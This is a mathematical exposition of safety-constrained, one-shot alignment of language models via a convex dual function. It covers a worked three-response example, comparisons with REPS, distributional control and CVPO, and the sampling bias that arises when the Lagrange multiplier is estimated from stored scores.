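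$$D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right].$$

Huang and colleagues derive this from the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula, which holds for any distribution $p$ and any bounded function $f$:

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{f}\big] = \max_{q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[f] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

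With $p = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $f = (r+\lambda h)/\beta$, the formula replaces the search over all policies on the right side with the single average on the left, taken over responses from the reference model. The developer already has that model and can sample from it. Once the scores $r$ and $g$ of those samples are stored, evaluating $D$ at another $\lambda$ takes only arithmetic.

In the three-response example,

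$$D(\lambda) = \log\!\big(0.5\,e^{2-1.5\lambda} + 0.3\,e^{1+0.5\lambda} + 0.2\,e^{0.5\lambda}\big).$$

The slope of $D$ has a direct meaning. Differentiating $\beta\log Z_\lambda$ gives the average of $h$ under the reference model with weights $\exp((r+\lambda h)/\beta)/Z_\lambda$. These weights are exactly the ratio $\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the result is the average of $h$ under $\pi_\lambda$:

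$$D'(\lambda) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]}_{\text{safety gain of }\pi_\lambda} -\; b.$$

A negative slope means that $\pi_\lambda$ misses the margin, and a positive slope means that it exceeds the margin.

For the second derivative, consider what a small increase in $\lambda$ does to the policy. The log-probability of a response changes at the rate $(g(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g\,|\,x])/\beta$, so responses that are safer than the policy's current average for that prompt gain probability and the others lose it. The average safety score on the prompt then rises at a rate equal to the variance of $g$ divided by $\beta$. Averaging over prompts gives

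$$D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}\big[g(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

A variance is never negative, so $D$ is convex and the safety gain never falls as $\lambda$ rises. $D''$ includes only variation among responses to the same prompt, so it is unaffected if some topics score lower than others whatever the model answers.

Convexity also follows from the definition, without any calculus. For each fixed policy the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$, and $D$ is the highest of all these lines at each point. (The appendix of Huang and colleagues has "minimum" here where it should have "maximum"; the lowest of a set of lines would be concave.)

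| $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Average safety | $D(\lambda)$ | $D'(\lambda)$ | $D''(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.784 | −0.569 | 1.550 | −1.069 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.572 | −0.145 | 1.115 | −0.645 | 0.979 |
| 1 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.916 | −0.160 | 0.884 |
| 1.195 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.901 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 1.5 | 0.153 | 0.693 | 0.932 | 0.193 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.875 | 1.080 | 0.375 | 0.234 |

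The table shows the three-response example with $b = 0.5$. As $\lambda$ increases, $D$ falls until the average safety score reaches 0.5 and rises afterwards. The multiplier is therefore the value of $\lambda$ at which a rising curve, the safety gain of $\pi_\lambda$, reaches $b$. The curve does not depend on $b$, so a developer can compute it once and read off the multiplier for each margin they want to compare. Huang and colleagues point out that the stored scores can also be reused for different values of $\beta$.

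### Solving the three-response example

With a margin of 0.5, the optimum gives A its largest permitted probability, 0.25, so the weight of A must be a third of the combined weight of B and C:

$$3\cdot 0.5\,e^{2-\lambda} = (0.3\,e + 0.2)\,e^{\lambda} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda^* = \tfrac12\log\frac{3\cdot 0.5\,e^{2}}{0.3\,e+0.2} \approx 1.195.$$

The resulting policy assigns A, B and C probabilities of about 0.250, 0.602 and 0.148. B remains about four times as likely as C, as it was at $\lambda = 0$. The two have the same safety score, so their relative probability depends only on reward and not on the multiplier.

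The average reward of this policy is 1.1023 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.2017, so its objective is 0.9006. The dual function at $\lambda^*$ has the same value. Without a safety requirement the best objective was 1.550, so the requirement lowers the objective by about 0.65. Almost all of this drop comes from lower reward, because the most helpful policy has a similar KL divergence, 0.192.

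If the most helpful policy already meets the margin, as it does in the example at $b = -0.6$, the slope of $D$ at zero is positive and the minimum over $\lambda \ge 0$ is at $\lambda^* = 0$. Without the condition $\lambda \ge 0$, the minimum would be at about −0.05, and a negative multiplier rewards the model for being unsafe. The policy would then give A more often than the most helpful policy, to bring its safety score down to exactly −0.6. Huang and colleagues note that the update rule in the constrained DPO method of Liu, Zheng and Sun does not prevent the multiplier from going negative, so it may solve a different problem from the intended one.

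The KL weight $\beta$ affects both the multiplier and how precisely the developer has to know it. With $\beta = 0.1$, which Huang and colleagues use in their experiments, the same margin needs $\lambda^* \approx 0.58$. The curve is much steeper, because $D''$ has $\beta$ in the denominator. Underestimating $\lambda^*$ by 0.05 would raise the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.48, compared with only 0.27 at $\beta = 1$.

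The method fails without a KL penalty. In the example, the dual function at $\beta = 0$ is the larger of $2-1.5\lambda$ and $1+0.5\lambda$. These lines cross at $\lambda = 0.5$, which is the correct multiplier but also the point where A and B tie. Always giving A then earns the same combined reward as the mixture that meets the margin, so training on that reward may not produce the mixture. With a positive $\beta$, each $\lambda$ has only one best policy, so fixing the multiplier also fixes the policy.

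### Why the minimizer solves the constrained problem

$D$ is smallest where $\pi_\lambda$ meets the margin exactly. We still have to show that no other policy that meets the margin does better.

Write $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the objective without the safety term. If a policy meets the margin, then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h] \ge 0$, so adding $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$ cannot lower its value. Hence, for every such policy and every $\lambda \ge 0$,

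$$J(\pi) \;\le\; L(\pi,\lambda) \;\le\; D(\lambda).$$

Each value of $D$ is thus an upper bound on what any sufficiently safe policy can achieve. This is weak duality, which holds for constrained problems in general. In the example, $D(1) = 0.916$, so no policy with the required margin scores above 0.916. This bound holds even though the policy $\pi_1$ misses the margin.

Each $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on $J$ for every policy that meets the margin, and the smallest bound is the useful one. Suppose that $D$ has its minimum at some $\lambda^* > 0$. The slope there is zero, so $\pi_{\lambda^*}$ meets the margin exactly and the safety term in the Lagrangian vanishes. If instead $\lambda^* = 0$, the slope at zero is not negative, so $\pi_0$ meets the margin, and the safety term vanishes because its weight is zero. In both cases $J(\pi_{\lambda^*}) = D(\lambda^*)$, so no policy that meets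 the margin can achieve a higher $J$, and strong duality holds.

This argument needs $D$ to have a minimum at a finite $\lambda$, and strict feasibility guarantees one. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy that exceeds the margin by $\xi > 0$. Then $D(\lambda) \ge J(\bar\pi) + \lambda\xi$, so $D$ must eventually rise and cannot keep falling forever. Comparing this bound at $\lambda^*$ with $D(0)$ also gives an upper limit on the multiplier:

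$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{D(0) - J(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the example, the policy that gives B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2 has an objective of 0.015 and exceeds the margin by 0.5, so the multiplier is at most $(1.550-0.015)/0.5 \approx 3.07$. This bound is loose, but a search for $\lambda^*$ need not go beyond it. At the largest attainable margin, $b = 1$, no finite multiplier is enough, and $D$ keeps falling towards 0.015 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it.

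The derivation treats every probability distribution over responses as an available policy. Its first step fails for a network with a fixed architecture, because the network's weights may not be able to produce $\pi_\lambda$, so $D(\lambda)$ need not be the best value the network can reach. The convexity behind strong duality also fails, because the average of two networks' output distributions is usually not the output of any one network of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues note that the network's own dual function is still convex but may have kinks, and that its minimum may lie above the best objective the network can achieve. Li and colleagues' main objection to one-shot methods is that training may not be able to reach the policy used in the calculation.

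### Uniqueness and the speed of the search

If the safety score varies among the reference model's responses for a nonzero share of prompts, $D''$ is positive everywhere and the multiplier is unique. The tilt changes the probabilities of responses but never reduces a positive one to zero, so the scores still vary at every finite $\lambda$. If, for each prompt, all responses had the same safety score, training could not change the average. $D$ would then be a straight line with slope $-b$, and no positive margin could be achieved.

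Huang and colleagues minimize $D$ by projected gradient descent. Each step moves the multiplier against the slope and sets it to zero if it would become negative:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_t - \alpha D'(\lambda_t)\big\}.$$

The rule resembles the multiplier updates of the iterated methods, but here the developer computes $D'$ from a weighted average of stored scores, without training a model between updates.

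The safe step size depends on the largest possible curvature. If no safety score exceeds $G$ in absolute value, its variance is at most $G^2$, so $D'' \le G^2/\beta$. Huang and colleagues print $G/\beta$ instead, which is too small whenever $G$ is greater than 1. If a prompt has two equally likely responses that score −10 and +10, for example, the variance is 100, while $G$ is 10. The step size $\alpha = \beta/G$ in their proof should accordingly be $\beta/G^2$. With this correction, the number of steps needed to come within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda^*$ is of order

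$$\frac{G^2}{\mu}\left(\log\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^*)^2}{\tau^2}\right),$$

where $\mu/\beta$ is the smallest curvature within a distance $\tau$ of $\lambda^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\tau$. The second term bounds the time it takes to get within $\tau$. After that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, so each further decimal place takes about the same number of steps.

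In the example $G = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, so a step size of 1 is safe. Starting from $\lambda = 0$, the multiplier moves to 1.069, 1.169, 1.189 and 1.194. Each later step cuts the error to about a quarter of its previous value, because the curvature at the solution is 0.75 and a step of size 1 multiplies the error by about $1 - 0.75$. Huang and colleagues plot the same pattern for a seven-billion-parameter model's scores, with several margins.

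Fast convergence is guaranteed only near the solution because the curve flattens as safety approaches its maximum. In the example, $D''$ drops from 0.75 at the solution to about 0.04 at $\lambda = 3$, where the policy almost never gives A. High safety margins put $\lambda^*$ in this flat region, so the multiplier rises steeply as $b$ approaches its largest attainable value.

With a single constraint, a developer can use bisection, which needs no step size. The sign of $D'$ shows whether a trial multiplier is too low or too high, so the developer can start with an interval that contains $\lambda^*$, test its midpoint, and keep the half that contains $\lambda^*$. Starting from the interval between 0 and 3.07, ten halvings locate $\lambda^*$ to within 0.003. The error in the curvature bound therefore has no practical effect on the one-constraint case, but it can cause trouble if the printed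 step size is used with safety scores that have a wide range.

### Several constraints and other penalties

A developer may want separate requirements, for instance on toxicity and privacy. Each then has its own score $g_j$, margin $b_j$ and multiplier $\lambda_j$, and the combined reward is $r + \sum_j \lambda_j g_j$. The dual function has one variable for each constraint and remains convex. Its gradient is the vector of safety gains minus the margins, and its matrix of second derivatives is the average covariance matrix of the scores divided by $\beta$. The multipliers are unique as long as no weighted combination of the scores depends on the prompt alone. If two scores are identical, only the sum of their multipliers is determined. Bisection no longer applies, so the multipliers can be found by projected gradient descent instead. Huang and colleagues prove their results for any number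 of constraints but test them with only one.

They also extend the method to penalties other than KL. An $f$-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of the probability ratio, $D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, and KL is the case $f(t) = t\log t$. With $f^*(s) = \max_{t\ge0}\{st - f(t)\}$, the dual function becomes

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{r+\lambda h}{\beta}-a\right)+a\right]\right].$$

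Each prompt has its own number $a$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. For KL, $f^*(s) = e^{s-1}$, and minimizing over $a$ gives the logarithm in the earlier formula. Other divergences may need a small numerical search for each prompt, but no training.

The approach also extends to MaxMin RLHF, where groups of users with different preferences each have their own reward model and the policy should do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Weights on the groups, which sum to one, replace $\lambda$. The best weights can be split between groups, although Huang and colleagues claim that they always fall on a single group and therefore suggest testing the groups one at a time. Suppose that two groups want opposite answers to a question, each valuing its own answer at 1 and the other at 0, and that the reference model gives both equally often. With $\beta = 1$, equal weights give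 the dual function its minimum of 0.5, and the best policy is the reference model unchanged. Putting all the weight on either group gives 0.62, and training on that group's reward would produce its preferred answer 73% of the time. Searching over all the weights avoids this mistake and is still a convex problem.

### Earlier methods that solved a small dual first

The reduction combines ideas that researchers had already used in robotics and text generation. An early example is the reinforcement learning method REPS, which Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) developed in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. They worried that a policy optimized for the best observed return soon loses what it learned from earlier data. REPS therefore maximizes the expected return while limiting the KL divergence of the new state-action distribution from the observed one.

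The solution has the tilted form, in which the new policy is the observed frequency of each action multiplied by $\exp(\delta/\eta)$ and rescaled. The Bellman error $\delta$ measures how much better an action turned out than expected from the value of its state, and $\eta$ is the multiplier on the KL limit. Peters and colleagues find $\eta$, together with the parameters that determine the state values, by using a standard optimizer to minimize a convex dual function estimated from recorded samples.

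REPS has no safety constraint. It also fixes a KL budget instead of a penalty weight, so $\eta$, which corresponds to $\beta$, is itself an unknown. Each new policy produces new data, on which the algorithm solves the dual again. As with every tilted policy, reweighting can make good behaviour more frequent only if the starting policy already shows it often enough to appear in the samples. In a table tennis simulation, REPS could stall at a success rate of about 39% when it started from a policy that succeeded on about 24% of attempts, while a better starting policy led to success rates of up to about 59%.

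Ten years later, *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) introduced a method for controlling the statistics of a language model's whole output, for instance to have every text be about sports and half of the texts mention a female character. Among all distributions with the required averages, the method uses the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This is again a tilted distribution, $p(x) \propto a(x)\exp(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x))$, where $x$ is now a text, $a$ is the original model, and the $\phi_i$ are the features whose averages are controlled.

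Their procedure has the same two stages as Huang and colleagues'. They first sample texts from the original model, reweight them to estimate the feature averages for any $\lambda$, and adjust $\lambda$ until the estimates match the targets. They then fix $\lambda$ and train a model once to approximate the tilted distribution. During training, they sample texts, weight each by how much more probable it is under the tilted distribution than under the model that generated it, and from time to time switch to sampling from the improved model.

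This method has no reward. In the three-response example, it would ignore helpfulness and require only an average safety score of 0.5. The multiplier would be $\tfrac12\log 3 \approx 0.55$, and the policy would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. A is as rare as in the constrained optimum, but the useless refusal C is twice as common. The requirements are also equalities, so a multiplier can be negative, and the method would make a model less safe if its average started above the target. For requirements that every text must meet, such as the one about sports, the multipliers can go to infinity, as they do for the largest attainable margin. Khalifa and colleagues cap them or, if all the requirements are of this kind, set the probability of texts that fail to zero.

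Constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO) adds both the reward and the safety limit. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for robots that must reach goals without hitting obstacles. At each iteration, they look for the action distribution with the highest expected return, subject to a limit $\epsilon_1$ on expected cost and a limit $\epsilon_2$ on the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_i$. The solution multiplies the current policy by $\exp((Q_r-\lambda Q_c)/\eta)$, where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ estimate the future reward and cost of an action. The two multipliers minimize the convex function

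$$\lambda\epsilon_1 + \eta\epsilon_2 + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_i(\cdot|s)}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\right]\right].$$

With $\eta$ fixed at $\beta$, states as prompts, actions as responses, and $h = \epsilon_1 - Q_c$, this is $D(\lambda)$ plus a constant. So the same dual function appeared in safe reinforcement learning two years before Huang and colleagues applied it to language models. Liu, Cen and colleagues also proved that the solution is usually unique. They chose a KL limit over a penalty because returns differ in scale from task to task, which makes a good penalty weight hard to guess.

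After solving the dual, CVPO fits the policy network to the tilted distribution by supervised learning. On robotic control tasks, it reached the same reward as the baseline methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer constraint violations. But when the researchers removed a second KL limit that keeps the network close to its previous version, the policy overfitted the current batch of data, and on some tasks it broke the safety limit or earned little reward.

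| Method | Aim | Unknowns in the dual | Tilts | Solves the dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPS | highest return | $\eta$ and the state-value parameters | observed data | at every policy update |
| Distributional control | smallest change to the model | one $\lambda$ per required average | original language model | once |
| CVPO | highest return under a cost limit | $\eta$ and $\lambda$ | current policy | at every iteration |
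| One-shot alignment | highest KL-penalized reward under a safety margin | $\lambda$ | reference model | once |

CVPO has to repeat its calculation because a robot's actions affect what happens next. The reward and cost that follow an action depend on how the policy behaves later, so $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ change whenever the policy does, and so does the mix of states the robot visits. In the alignment problem, the model gives one response to one prompt and receives its scores. The prompt distribution, the score models and the reference model in the penalty all stay fixed, so the dual only has to be solved once.

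The same reasoning suggests that one-shot alignment would stop working in long conversations, where the model's answers influence what the user writes next. If the whole conversation were treated as a single response and scored at the end, the tilted distribution would reweight the user's messages along with the model's, even though training changes only how the model responds. The closed form would then no longer describe a policy the developer can train, and the multiplier it gives may be wrong.

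## Estimating the multiplier from sampled responses

The dual function averages over all prompts and over every response the reference model could give to each one, so a developer has to estimate both averages from samples. Huang and colleagues do this with a short calculation on stored scores, and its accuracy depends mostly on how many responses they draw for each prompt.

### The estimator

Take $K$ prompts and draw $I$ responses to each from the reference model. Let $r_{ki}$ and $g_{ki}$ be the scores of response $i$ to prompt $k$, and let $\bar g$ be the average safety score of all $KI$ responses. For a trial multiplier $\lambda$, each response gets the weight

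$$w_{ki}(\lambda)=\frac{\exp\big((r_{ki}+\lambda g_{ki})/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{I}\exp\big((r_{kj}+\lambda g_{kj})/\beta\big)},$$

so the weights for one prompt add up to one. This formula is the softmax function, which language models also use to turn scores into token probabilities. The estimated safety gain and the estimated slope of the dual function are

$$\hat S(\lambda)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{I}w_{ki}(\lambda)\,g_{ki}-\bar g,\qquad \hat D'(\lambda)=\hat S(\lambda)-b.$$

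Suppose four draws from the reference model in the three-response example give A, A, B and C. At $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$ their combined rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 1, so B gets a weight of 0.475 and each of the other draws gets 0.175. The estimated average safety score is $0.475+0.175-2\cdot0.175=0.30$, close to the true value of 0.34. The calculation doesn't need the reference probabilities, because responses that are more likely under the reference model already tend to appear more often in the sample.

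The slope $\hat D'$ is the exact derivative of

$$\hat D(\lambda)=\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left(\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{ki}+\lambda(g_{ki}-\bar g-b)}{\beta}\right)\right),$$

which is the dual function of an imaginary reference model that gives only the sampled responses, each equally often. It is therefore convex for the same reason as $D$, and bisection finds its minimizer $\hat\lambda$ without any change. Once the scores are on disk, the search adds no randomness of its own.

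Generating and scoring the responses takes most of the computation, and it does not involve $\beta$, $b$ or $\lambda$. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each, so evaluating the slope once takes 128,000 exponentials, which a laptop computes in well under a second. The stored scores can be reused for every margin and every $\beta$, but a new score model requires scoring all the responses again, and a new reference model requires generating and scoring new responses.

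The responses also have to come from the same distribution that appears in the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues list a *top-p* value of 0.9 for generation, a common setting that samples each token from only the most likely ones, which together make up 90% of the probability. If they also used this setting for the stored data, the samples come from a truncated version of the reference model that excludes any response containing a discarded token. The estimate would then apply to a tilt of that truncated version.

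### Why fair samples give a biased estimate

The numerator and denominator of the softmax average are each unbiased (correct on average over repeated draws), but their ratio is biased because both depend on the same few responses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that it shrinks quickly once $I$ is large enough.

The logarithm in $\hat D$ also makes $\hat D(\lambda)$ too low on average at every $\lambda$, because the logarithm is concave and so the average of the logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Unlike $D(\lambda)$, $\hat D(\lambda)$ is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on what a sufficiently safe policy can achieve.

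If each prompt has only one sampled response, that response gets all the weight for every $\lambda$. The weighted average then equals $\bar g$, so the estimated gain is zero and $\hat D$ is a straight line with slope $-b$. No multiplier meets a positive margin, however many prompts are used.

With four responses per prompt in the three-response example, weighting can raise the estimated safety score. But one prompt in 16 draws A four times, and no weighting can make that sample safe. As $\lambda$ grows, the estimated average safety score therefore approaches $\tfrac{15}{16}-\tfrac1{16}=0.875$, while the true value approaches 1. The table assumes an unlimited number of prompts, so only the bias remains.

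| Responses per prompt | Estimated average safety at $\lambda=1$ | Highest estimate at any $\lambda$ | $\hat\lambda$ for a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 0.235 | 0.875 | 1.44 |
| unlimited | 0.340 | 1 | 1.195 |

A developer who used four responses per prompt would train with $\lambda=1.44$. The best policy for that multiplier has an average safety score of 0.66, so it exceeds the margin by 0.16 and is less helpful as a result.

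The bias can also go the other way. For large $I$, the error in a prompt's estimated average safety score is approximately

$$-\frac1I\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},\;g(x,y)\right).$$

At a high multiplier, the tilt raises the probability of the safest responses the most, so the covariance is positive, the estimate is too low and $\hat\lambda$ is too high. At a low multiplier, the tilt mainly raises the probability of the most helpful responses. If these are unsafe, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. With a margin of −0.3 and four responses per prompt, the example gives $\hat\lambda\approx0.25$ when the correct value is 0.34, and the resulting policy has an average safety of −0.38. So when the margin allows safety to fall, sampling too few responses can produce a model that is less safe than the developer specified.

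Because the leading error shrinks in proportion to $1/I$, a developer can remove most of it without new samples. They compute the estimate from all the responses and again from random halves of each prompt's responses, then subtract the second estimate from twice the first. In the example at $\lambda=1$, the estimates from four and two responses give $2\cdot0.235-0.139\approx0.33$, close to the true 0.34. This correction works only when the weights are spread over many responses.

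### How far a finite sample can tilt

Reweighting a sample can move it only so far from where it started. The KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{I}w_i\log(I\,w_i)\;=\;\log I+\sum_{i=1}^{I}w_i\log w_i\;\le\;\log I,$$

with equality when one response has all the weight. For $I=128$ the limit is 4.85 nats, a nat being the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. If the true tilted policy is 10 nats from the reference model on some prompt, no weighting of 128 responses can represent it. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use a related formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. When no two rewards are equal, the resulting policy has a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$ from the reference model, or 3.86 nats for $n=128$.

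The sample size therefore has to grow exponentially with the KL divergence, as it does for any estimate that uses importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to learn about another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples are both necessary and sufficient when the logarithm of the probability ratio stays close to its average. One of their theorems covers the case here, in which the weights are known only up to a constant and the normalizer has to be estimated from the same sample. A policy 2 nats from the reference model needs on the order of 7 responses per prompt, and one 7 nats away needs about 1,100.

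These figures are orders of magnitude. To bring the first term of Chatterjee and Diaconis's basic error bound down to 0.1, a developer would need 10,000 times as many responses as the threshold, and they say that they did not try to make the bounds useful for practitioners. The lower limit on the sample size is more informative. If the tilted policy is 10 nats away and the developer draws 128 responses, there is at least a 92% chance that the sample contains no response whose probability the tilt raises by a factor of more than about 1,700. Such responses account for most of the tilted policy's probability when the log-ratio stays close to 10.

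A small sample is sometimes enough to estimate a small probability under the tilted policy. For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the tilted policy in the formula with the same policy restricted to that event. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates these bounds and adds a necessary and sufficient condition for the estimate to converge. In the three-response example, if the event is an unsafe response, the restricted policy always gives A. This policy is only $\log 2$ away from the reference model, so a handful of samples is enough however rare A has become under the tilted policy. The sample must still contain enough safe responses to estimate the normalizer.

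### Checking the weights

A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. It equals $I$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single response has all the weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects it to the average squared probability ratio

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\lambda}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

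and shows that a sample much larger than $\rho$ is enough for accurate averages of bounded quantities. The effective sample size is roughly $I/\rho$. At the solution of the three-response example $\rho$ is 1.44, so 128 weighted responses are worth about 89 unweighted ones.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes a version based on KL divergence, which divides $I$ by the exponential of the weights' divergence from equal weights. This number also ranges from 1 to $I$, and it equals 1 exactly when the divergence reaches its limit of $\log I$. A developer can compute either number for every prompt from the stored scores, at the multiplier they intend to use.

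A low effective sample size is a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable, but a high one is only weak evidence that it is reliable. Suppose we sample four responses to a prompt in the three-response example and all four are A. The weights are then equal and both measures give an effective sample size of 4, the maximum, although the sample contains none of the responses that the safe policy would give. Chatterjee and Diaconis similarly call the variance estimated from the sample inherently unreliable as a test of convergence. It is safer to compute $\hat\lambda$ from 32, 64 and 128 responses per prompt and check whether it is still changing.

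### How many prompts and how many responses

Huang and colleagues varied the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt. With 128 responses per prompt, $\hat\lambda$ stabilized at about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. With 1,000 prompts, $\hat\lambda$ was too high when they used fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, and the error was greater for large margins. They advise developers to worry more about the number of responses than about the number of prompts.

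Adding prompts reduces the noise but not the bias. Each prompt contributes one estimate of its own safety gain, and the random error of the average over prompts falls as $1/\sqrt K$. If gains differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 5, the error is about 0.20 points of safety with 600 prompts and 0.16 with 1,000. Differences in the general level of safety between topics mostly cancel, because $\bar g$ comes from the same prompts as the weighted average. The bias is the same for every set of prompts, so with too few responses per prompt, a larger $K$ only makes the estimate settle more closely around a wrong value. For the same reason, a bootstrap over prompts, which recomputes $\hat\lambda$ on many random resamples of them, would not reveal the bias.

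The error is largest at large margins for two reasons. First, the safest responses to a prompt are often rare, and a small sample tends to miss them. The estimated gain cannot exceed the average gap between the safety of a prompt's safest sampled response and the prompt's mean safety, and this gap keeps widening as $I$ grows. Second, the curve of safety against $\lambda$ is flat at high multipliers, so making up for a small underestimate of the gain takes a large increase in $\lambda$.

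### From an error in the multiplier to an error in safety

Huang and colleagues list the safety gain that the estimator predicts at each of the eight multipliers they used for training:

| $\lambda$ | Predicted safety gain |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 |

The safety gain rises by about 6.5 points per unit of $\lambda$ between $\lambda=0.10$ and 0.75, but by only about 1.1 points per unit between 1.25 and 2.00. An error of 0.1 in the multiplier therefore changes safety by about 0.65 points in the first range and 0.11 points in the second.

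The same slopes also show how errors in the estimated gain affect the multiplier. If the estimator understates the gain by 0.2 points, $\hat\lambda$ is too high by 0.03 in the steep range and by 0.18 in the flat range. In both cases the policy overshoots the margin by about 0.2 points, the size of the estimator's error. A plot of $\hat\lambda$ against sample size can therefore make the estimate look much worse for safety at large margins than it is. Plotting the safety gain itself would be more useful.

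Near the optimum, the overshoot lowers the KL-penalized reward by about $\lambda$ units for each extra point of safety. At a multiplier of 1.25, raising $\lambda$ by 0.1 adds 0.11 points of safety and lowers the reward by about 0.14 units. The same increase at a multiplier of 0.35 adds about 0.65 points and lowers the reward by roughly 0.26 units. Estimating $\lambda$ precisely therefore matters most at moderate margins, where the estimator also performs best.

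These figures are calculated as if the predicted curve were correct. That curve comes from the same 128 responses per prompt, so it cannot reveal a bias that remains at that sample size.

### Small penalties and the best of 128

The weights depend on differences in combined reward divided by $\beta$. Huang and colleagues train with $\beta=0.1$, and their algorithm uses the same symbol for the penalty in both stages. The score models give safety scores from about −20 to 20 and helpfulness scores from about −20 to 10. With unscaled scores and $\beta=0.1$, a response whose combined reward is 0.5 higher than another's gets $e^5\approx150$ times the weight.

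A rough calculation suggests how concentrated the weights would be. The best of 128 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a predicted gain of 5.39 implies that safety scores for one prompt typically have a standard deviation of at least 2. If the combined reward varies by the same amount, the top two of 128 responses differ by 0.7 on average, and a difference of this size gives the top response about 1,100 times the weight of the second. On roughly three in four prompts, the second response would have less than a tenth of the top response's weight. At $\beta=1$, the same average difference would give the top response only twice the weight of the second.

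So at $\beta=0.1$ the softmax probably comes close to picking the single best of 128 responses. This inference assumes that the scores are roughly normal and that the dual step uses the same $\beta$ as training. It would fail if the code rescales the scores before weighting them.

If the inference is right, the sample is far too small to describe the exact optimum. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ produces a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $s=2$ and $\beta=1$, this is 2 nats, which 128 responses can easily represent. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 200 nats, which no sample could represent. Real scores are bounded, so the true divergence is surely lower, but it could still be well above 4.85 nats. The estimated gain would then keep rising slowly with more responses, since the best of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with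 2.6 for 128 draws. For a large margin, $\hat\lambda$ would slowly fall as the gain rose. These slow changes are easy to mistake for convergence on a plot that ends at 128 responses.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the same estimator in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They use samples from the untrained model to predict how much reward the best policy could gain at a given KL divergence. They write the gain as a covariance, which for one prompt reduces to the weighted average reward minus the plain average. Replacing the reward that sets the weights with $r+\lambda g$, and the reward being measured with $g$, gives exactly Huang and colleagues' estimate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the estimator converges to the true value as the sample grows, provided that a few averages are finite.

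Their experiments include a safety task with a seven-billion-parameter model and KL penalties from 0.05 to 5. The estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but they converged more slowly for small penalties, which the researchers list as a limitation. For their final curves they used 10,000 samples per prompt, about 80 times as many as Huang and colleagues. Even with that many samples, their estimate of the KL divergence cannot exceed 9.2 nats, because it equals the divergence of the sample weights from equal weights.

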